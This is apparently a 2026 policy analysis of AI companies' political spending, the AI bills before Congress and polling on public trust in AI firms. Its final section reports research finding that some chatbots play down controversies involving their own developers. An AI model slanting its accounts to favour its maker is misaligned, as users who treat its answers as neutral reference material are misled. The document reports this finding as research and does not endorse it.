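Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. The groups' separate tallies add up to eleven because both include Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage herself warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave.

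There is some evidence that AI mattered more than Hashim suggests. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that AI affected issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. The poll doesn't show how many seats changed hands because of AI, since a voter can call it a major factor and still vote for their usual party. The ballot measures are clearer evidence because they concerned only data centres, though people who opposed data centres over noise and electricity bills may have no opinion on catastrophic risk.

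### Why win rates don't measure influence

A group can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who are sure to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, reported success in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In the Texas primaries in March, American Mission also backed two candidates who won outright, spending $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann. According to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*, neither race was ever close. Such spending doesn't change who gets elected, though it may earn a future legislator's goodwill.

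A low win rate can also hide influence, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decide not to write. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes an observer who thinks these groups mainly want to send a message to other candidates. If the $8.1 million campaign against Bores persuaded ten other Democrats not to propose AI laws, it would still count as one win in one race.

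Such threats are probably less effective after the November elections. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear Leading the Future less, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to lobbying disclosures. These disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but not what it asked for, so a leaked draft can be much more informative.

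On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill legislators were already considering. They had grounds to criticise three parts of it, all of which Anthropic had discussed publicly in June.

The draft would not require outside evaluators of a developer's models to have a licence, so the government could not revoke the licence of one that was too lenient with its clients. Anthropic's June framework had at least suggested that government agencies rate evaluators.

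The draft would let the government block a model only if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After the forced withdrawal of its models in June, Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved, because a court would protect developers from officials who dislike them. But "imminent" is a very high standard. If tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the risk would be serious, but the government might struggle to prove it was imminent if nobody was known to be planning to make one. Congress could keep the court's role and use a lower standard that Anthropic's framework had mentioned, an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk.

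The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had said it would accept this only in exchange for federal rules at least as strict as the strongest it had proposed. After the criticism, the company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported. The wording may have been a drafting error, but Anthropic promised to correct it only after people outside Congress had read the text.

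### The proposals before Congress in December

The debate had been turning against the industry since the summer. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, they and four colleagues introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Alliance for a Better Future called that version "a serious step forward" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, so industry allies could evidently accept federal oversight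 when it came with limits on the states.

By early December, Trahan had revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and legislators had made two stronger proposals. The table compares all three, as described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), with Anthropic's October draft.

| | Who decides on a release | Who evaluates the model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
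| Anthropic's draft | The developer, unless the government convinces a court of imminent catastrophic risk | Outsiders without a licence | Overrides some |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | The developer, though the government can block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The government, which must approve each advanced model first | Independent verification organisations | Keeps stronger ones |
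| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; models must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or public use | Keeps stronger ones |

The SAFE draft also has the most demanding liability rule, under which a developer would be liable if its model took unintended actions against third parties. If that rule had applied in July, Hugging Face could have relied on it against OpenAI.

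SAFE is also the only proposal that directly addresses the pace of AI development. It would let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, and so ban fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long delay given how fast AI is advancing, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

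None of the three proposals is law. Hashim estimated that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republican votes to pass most bills. President Trump would still have to sign them. SAFE has one Republican supporter, Maloy.

### Whether private conduct matches public calls

Meta's spending is broadly consistent with what it has said. The company opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the European code and funds groups that work against strict state rules. It has signed voluntary commitments but has never campaigned for a strict law.

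Google is harder to judge because its leadership endorsed Amodei's September essay weeks after Chenoweth reported that Google was one of the main sources of money in state races. Whether the endorsement conflicts with the spending depends on the AI policies of the candidates it helped.

OpenAI has the widest gap between its public statements on regulation and its leaders' political spending. Altman asked the Senate to require licences in 2023 and called for regulation at the United Nations in September 2026. Yet Brockman helped to pay for the campaign against a politician who co-wrote New York's law, and Transformer described Leading the Future as at least partly the idea of Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs. OpenAI could argue that Brockman's gift was personal and that supporting federal rules is compatible with opposing state ones. This argument is less convincing because Leading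 the Future wants light federal rules. Hashim and colleagues report that Altman and Brockman have since called for standards to ensure people "remain in control of the future", but do not say which of the bills, if any, the two men support.

Anthropic's spending on Public First, which campaigns for binding rules, is consistent with its public position. Its private October draft is much less so, because in it Anthropic asked for less on evaluators and blocking than the June framework did, and far less than Amodei's five principles of 30 November. One innocent explanation is that Anthropic wanted something that could pass a Republican Congress and a president hostile to regulation. If so, it had conceded what it expected its opponents to demand before legislators began bargaining with it.

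The election took place after the October draft and before the essay. Hashim predicted on 4 November that AI companies would soften their opposition to regulation to avoid upsetting the new Congress, and a company risks less by calling for strict rules once they look likely anyway. The SAFE draft now contains much of what Amodei requested, including embedded evaluators, limits on pace and liability for developers. If Anthropic lobbies for those provisions when Congress begins to amend the text, that will be stronger evidence of its position than the essay. If it again asks for a requirement that risk be "imminent", the October draft will have been the better guide to its position.

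## How the public responds: surveys and experiments

Most voters had reasons other than AI for electing the Congress that will decide on these bills, so surveys are a more direct measure of what the public thinks of AI companies. Surveys can show whether trust rose or fell while the companies were making safety promises, but not whether the promises caused the change. To test that, researchers need experiments in which they decide who sees which message.

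### Confidence in AI companies since 2024

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, both in August 2024 and in February 2026 (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Only 8% had quite a bit or a great deal of confidence each time. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%.

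Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the figures for Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions, although the overall figure for companies did not change.

| Little or no confidence in | Group | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |
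| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |

Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden between the two surveys, which probably explains most of the change in views of the government. Views of the companies moved in the same directions, but by less. Opinions of AI companies may partly reflect opinions of Trump, who was friendly with many of the companies' leaders.

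During those 18 months, frontier developers published or revised their safety frameworks, most of them signed the European code, and California passed SB 53. OpenAI and xAI also faced lawsuits and inquiries over harm to users. The good and bad news may have offset each other, or most people may not have noticed either. Pew finished its second survey on 23 February 2026, the day before Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause and Pete Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum, so the trend can't show how people reacted to the main events of 2026.

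Chatbot use meanwhile increased, so companies can evidently gain customers without gaining trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although Pew changed the wording of that question slightly.

Polls from the autumn of 2026 were also unfavourable to the industry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in late September. In November, 33% had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest, the lowest share for any group Pew asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*). Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reports that three in five Britons dislike the big AI firms. However, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies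 compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay. In February, 63% told Pew that it was advancing too quickly. The polling centre AP-NORC began a survey twelve days after the essay and found that 64% held this view (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The two questions differ slightly, so a small shift in opinion could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one.

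### How wording changes the answers

Roser, the researcher behind Our World in Data, compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). All five used probability samples, which means that the pollsters chose people at random instead of letting them sign up. In June, Pew asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, or equally both. 9% were more excited, 52% were more concerned and 37% were equally both. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, without offering a middle option. 34% expected more good and 55% more harm. The positive share was almost four times as large as in Pew's survey, but the negative share was nearly the same.

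In the May Gallup survey that Roser includes, 9% of respondents were positive, and there was again a middle option. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so this result doesn't depend on one pollster's choice of words, although any single percentage does. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), which the polling company Morning Consult published in May, contrasts even more. It listed 16 criticisms of American AI companies and counted how many people agreed with each.

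| Subject | When pollsters asked about it separately | When it was one of 16 criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 64% said AI was developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 31% agreed that AI companies were moving too fast |
| Human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten it (Quinnipiac) | 20% agreed there was a real risk that the companies' products would end civilisation |
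| Company leaders | 74% had little or no trust in them (Quinnipiac) | 28% agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies |

A separate question makes everyone consider the subject, but people reading a long list can skip anything they have never thought about. The wording also differs in strength. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" and still not call it a real risk. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival, which is true only in the sense that they don't rule it out.

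Polls disagree about which age group worries most. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, against 37% of those aged 50 and over. But in a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those aged 65 and over (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The institute asked a different question and used opt-in web panels, which anyone can join. Roser excludes opt-in polls because they can be badly wrong. One found that 20% of young Americans called the Holocaust a myth, but Pew got 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

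### Trust in particular companies

Morning Consult also asks people whether they trust individual brands to do the right thing. The table shows the US results for March and April 2026. Net trust is the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6.0 points |
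| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |
| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | −5.5 |

Anthropic had the best safety grades in the industry and had just made headlines for refusing the Pentagon's terms, yet almost three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of it. Those who did trusted it by nearly two to one, a better ratio than OpenAI's but worse than Gemini's. Its score rose 1.4 points over the year, which is too small a gain to mean much. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand, and even with 5,000 in both months, chance could move Anthropic's score by about 2 points. These figures therefore show no clear rise to match the surge in Claude downloads after the Pentagon dispute.

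Gemini gained the most, although Google has not campaigned on safety as Anthropic has. Its gain may reflect its wider reach, since Google can promote it through its search engine. xAI lost the most, in the year that included Grok's sexualised images. Perplexity, an AI search company that had no comparable scandal, lost almost as much (5.4 points), so xAI's loss may not show that people punish visible harm more than they reward promises.

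Americans are also unusually distrustful. ChatGPT's net trust was 18 points in the United States and 11 in Britain, but 73 in India and 80 in Nigeria. Net trust rose in most of the countries for which Laughlin reports a change over the year. A company that wants trust worldwide may therefore gain more by offering a useful product where few people are hostile to AI than by reassuring Americans.

In Morning Consult's survey, only 13% of respondents agreed that American AI companies were upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and 13% agreed that the companies sincerely wanted to limit potential harm. A third said the companies dismissed or played down legitimate concerns. Morning Consult asked these questions on 6 May, a month after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. However, respondents were judging the whole industry, and one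 company's candour may not change their view of the others.

### What people think of the companies' proposals

Verasight, a survey company founded by academics, asked Americans in June 2026 why AI companies were proposing rules for their own industry. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% answered that the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies and only 9% that they were mainly meant to protect the public. 15% thought both motives counted equally, and 33% said they didn't know enough to judge. The answer options included explanations, and the one about benefiting the companies mentioned shaping regulation to favour established firms, which may have suggested the idea to some respondents.

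The same people strongly supported rules much like those the companies had proposed. Disclosure of safety tests and independent review of the strongest models before release each had 89% support, and 80% would let the government block a risky system. Since 89% support disclosure, a kind of rule Anthropic recommends, and 43% think such companies propose rules mainly for their own benefit, at least about a third of Americans must hold both views.

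The 89% figure is probably somewhat too high because the results count no one as unsure. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, which let people say they were unsure, 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release. But Quinnipiac polled a random sample and still found that 86% favoured independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports on a survey taken while Anthropic and the government were in dispute over the safety of Fable 5. In the survey, 30% of respondents trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the dispute to have an opinion. Even Democrats tended to side with the Trump administration. When asked about such disputes in general, 49% wanted the government to have the final say and 16% wanted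 the companies to have it.

The AI Policy Institute also found that voters preferred safety standards led by the government to standards led by companies, by 62% to 24%. Yet two-thirds of Americans had told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and in Morning Consult's survey it did worse than AI companies when people judged who would use AI responsibly. People may still prefer government oversight because they can vote the government out, or simply because it isn't selling the product.

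### The rise in AI's popularity in October 2026

Navigator Research, a progressive group that advises on political messaging, found that opinions of AI improved soon after industry leaders called for a slowdown. The share of Americans who viewed AI favourably rose from 42% in September to 46% on 1 to 5 October, while the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 51% to 45% (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, 2026). An executive might conclude that being candid about AI's dangers makes it more popular.

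The details don't support this. The table gives net favourability for the two groups in which Navigator reports large gains.

| Group | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |
| Men aged 55 and over | +10 | −10 | +12 |

Both groups had mostly returned to where they were in December, so the September figures may be the unusual ones. Alarming news that month could have pushed them down, or Navigator may have happened to interview more sceptics. If each survey had 1,000 respondents, chance alone could have shifted net favourability among all Americans by about 8 points, and the actual change was 10.

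Republicans had another reason to warm to AI. On 29 September, two days before the October survey began, Trump hosted AI leaders in Washington, signed the Accord and argued that the companies should regulate themselves. Republicans who followed the president's lead would have become more favourable to AI regardless of what Amodei wrote. This explanation is uncertain too, because 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", which came out of the same event.

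Amodei was an unlikely cause because 83% of Americans didn't know who he was, though people can hear a warning without remembering who gave it. Only 6% of Americans liked him, and 12% didn't. Sam Altman was unfamiliar to 65% and also had more critics than admirers. A more favourable view of AI isn't the same as more trust in the companies that make it, and Quinnipiac found that views on whether AI would do more harm than good had hardly changed since March.

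### Experiments on voluntary programmes

Polls can't show what people would have thought if the companies had promised nothing. The closest experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether companies can forestall regulation by regulating themselves. They ran experiments with ordinary voters, government officials, and activists reached through the bird conservation group Audubon. Participants learned about voluntary environmental programmes and said how much regulation they wanted.

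Relatively modest industry programmes reduced support for much stricter rules among voters, activists and officials. The effect on activists and officials is the most striking, since one would expect them to be harder to fool than a casual voter. The programmes reduced support most when every company took part.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) describes two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. It found that public support for a law could rise when companies announced a change, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. An announcement can draw attention to a problem that people hadn't considered, and some may also take it as an endorsement of the law.

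The two results are easier to reconcile once one looks at which law people had in mind.

| | Malhotra and colleagues | *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* |
|---|---|---|
| What companies did | Joined modest voluntary programmes | Announced that they were changing a practice |
| What law people judged | One much stricter than the programme | One requiring the practice that companies had adopted |
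| Effect on support for the law | It fell, most of all when every company joined | It could rise, depending on people's politics |

A voluntary step may therefore weaken support for a law that goes well beyond it, while strengthening support for a law that requires only the same step. For example, a voter who hears that all the egg producers in a state have bought larger cages might see less need to ban cages, but could easily accept a law requiring larger ones, because the industry has shown that it can afford them.

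For AI, this would mean that publishing safety frameworks makes it easier to pass a law that requires them, like SB 53, and harder to pass one that requires a licence. Scott Wiener and the California Chamber of Commerce both seem to have understood this in 2024, when Wiener cited companies' voluntary promises in support of SB 1047 and the Chamber cited the same promises against it.

Surveys that only measure trust in AI companies and support for regulation also cannot show how one affects the other. Someone who trusts the companies may want fewer rules because the rules seem unnecessary, but a general trust in institutions could lead the same person to trust both companies and regulators. Party loyalty can also affect both answers. Depending on who is in the sample, people who trust companies more could support regulation less, more, or about as much as others do. Researchers can separate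 these effects only by changing people's trust and seeing whether their support for regulation changes too.

The effect that Malhotra and colleagues found may also be weaker in AI because some developers, such as DeepSeek, have made no comparable commitment, so the promises do not cover the whole industry. Many people also already distrust AI companies, and those who follow the news know that some promises have lapsed. Three years after the first White House commitments, large majorities still wanted binding rules. This suggests the promises did not satisfy the public, though support for regulation might have been even higher without them.

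### Warnings of extinction and concern about present harm

Critics of the companies fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how worried they were about different dangers.

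The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harm, so one worry doesn't seem to displace the other. Present harm worried them more to begin with, and American polls show a similar order of priorities. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

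The experiments measured what individuals thought shortly after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts them as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that they don't show what happens to institutions' priorities, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Because a legislature has limited time, one concern could displace another there even if its members hold both.

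*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the wider claim that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms. It reports that attention to those harms has not fallen, and has sometimes grown, alongside such talk. This isn't conclusive, since attention to current harms might otherwise have grown faster. But within two weeks in the autumn of 2025, California enacted both SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and a law to protect suicidal users of companion chatbots.

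Hoes and Gilardi's result is also relevant to the suspicion that companies talk about extinction to advertise their products. If warnings make the public more worried about catastrophe, they are a strange way to win over ordinary people, though they might still impress investors, who could take them as evidence of a powerful product. The experiments didn't test how investors respond, or whether a warning has a different effect when it comes from a company building the technology.

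### The missing test of companies' safety claims

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a frontier developer's own safety claims make people trust it more or want less regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied preferences about AI rules with a choice experiment in seven countries. In such experiments, people choose between packages whose features the researchers vary at random. For example, if people picked a package 58% of the time when it included independent inspection and 42% of the time when it didn't, inspection would raise a package's chances of being chosen by 16 percentage points, averaged over its other features. This method reveals more than a poll in which nearly everyone says yes to safety, because people have to weigh one feature against another. However, people's choices between rules don't directly show whether they would believe a company.

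An experiment within Verasight's June survey shows that the person behind a proposal can matter. Verasight asked about a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing politician, to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. It told only some respondents, chosen at random, that the plan was his.

| Support for the plan | Without Sanders's name | With Sanders's name |
|---|---|---|
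| All Americans | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

If Verasight divided the survey's 1,690 respondents equally, about 845 saw each version. With groups of that size, the five-point difference among all Americans could be due to chance. The 11-point fall among Republicans is harder to dismiss as chance, though it is based on fewer people. Most of them would already have had an opinion of Sanders. Attaching Amodei's name to a proposal might have very little effect, because so few people have heard of him.

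Researchers could test a company's claim in the same way fairly cheaply. For example, they could randomly assign people to one of four versions of Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed training its next model by six weeks.

| What people read | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|
| An unrelated article | How much people trust the company without the announcement |
| The company's announcement | Whether the claim alone changes trust |
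| The announcement, with confirmation from an independent evaluator | Whether outside checking makes it more believable |
| The announcement, with news that the company has dropped an earlier promise | Whether a broken promise cancels the benefit |

All participants would then say how much they trusted the company and whether they supported two laws, one requiring no more than the company already does and one much stricter. With 1,000 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect differences of about six percentage points or more. They would need to ask again some weeks later, because an effect that disappears within days would be of little use to a company facing an election or a vote in Congress.

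Any company with an advertising budget can test which version of a safety announcement people like best and keep the results private. Academics could do more to inform the public by testing whether people can tell a promise that a company has kept from one that it has only worded well.

### What chatbots say about their makers

People also learn about AI companies from the companies' own products. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of American adults use chatbots to search for information, 13% use them to get news, and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Finke and Casper (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies involving their own developers.

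A model trained to sound polite and balanced, or trained on a lot of its maker's writing, might describe its maker gently even if the company didn't intend it. The effect on readers would be the same. Someone who asks ChatGPT what happened at Hugging Face in July, for example, is relying on OpenAI's product for an account of OpenAI's mistakes. Readers of a press release know the company is speaking for itself, but many people treat a chatbot's answer as neutral reference material.

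Users could ask a rival's chatbot the same question and compare the answers, but many probably won't, since Pew's survey found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and at most 24% use any one of its rivals.
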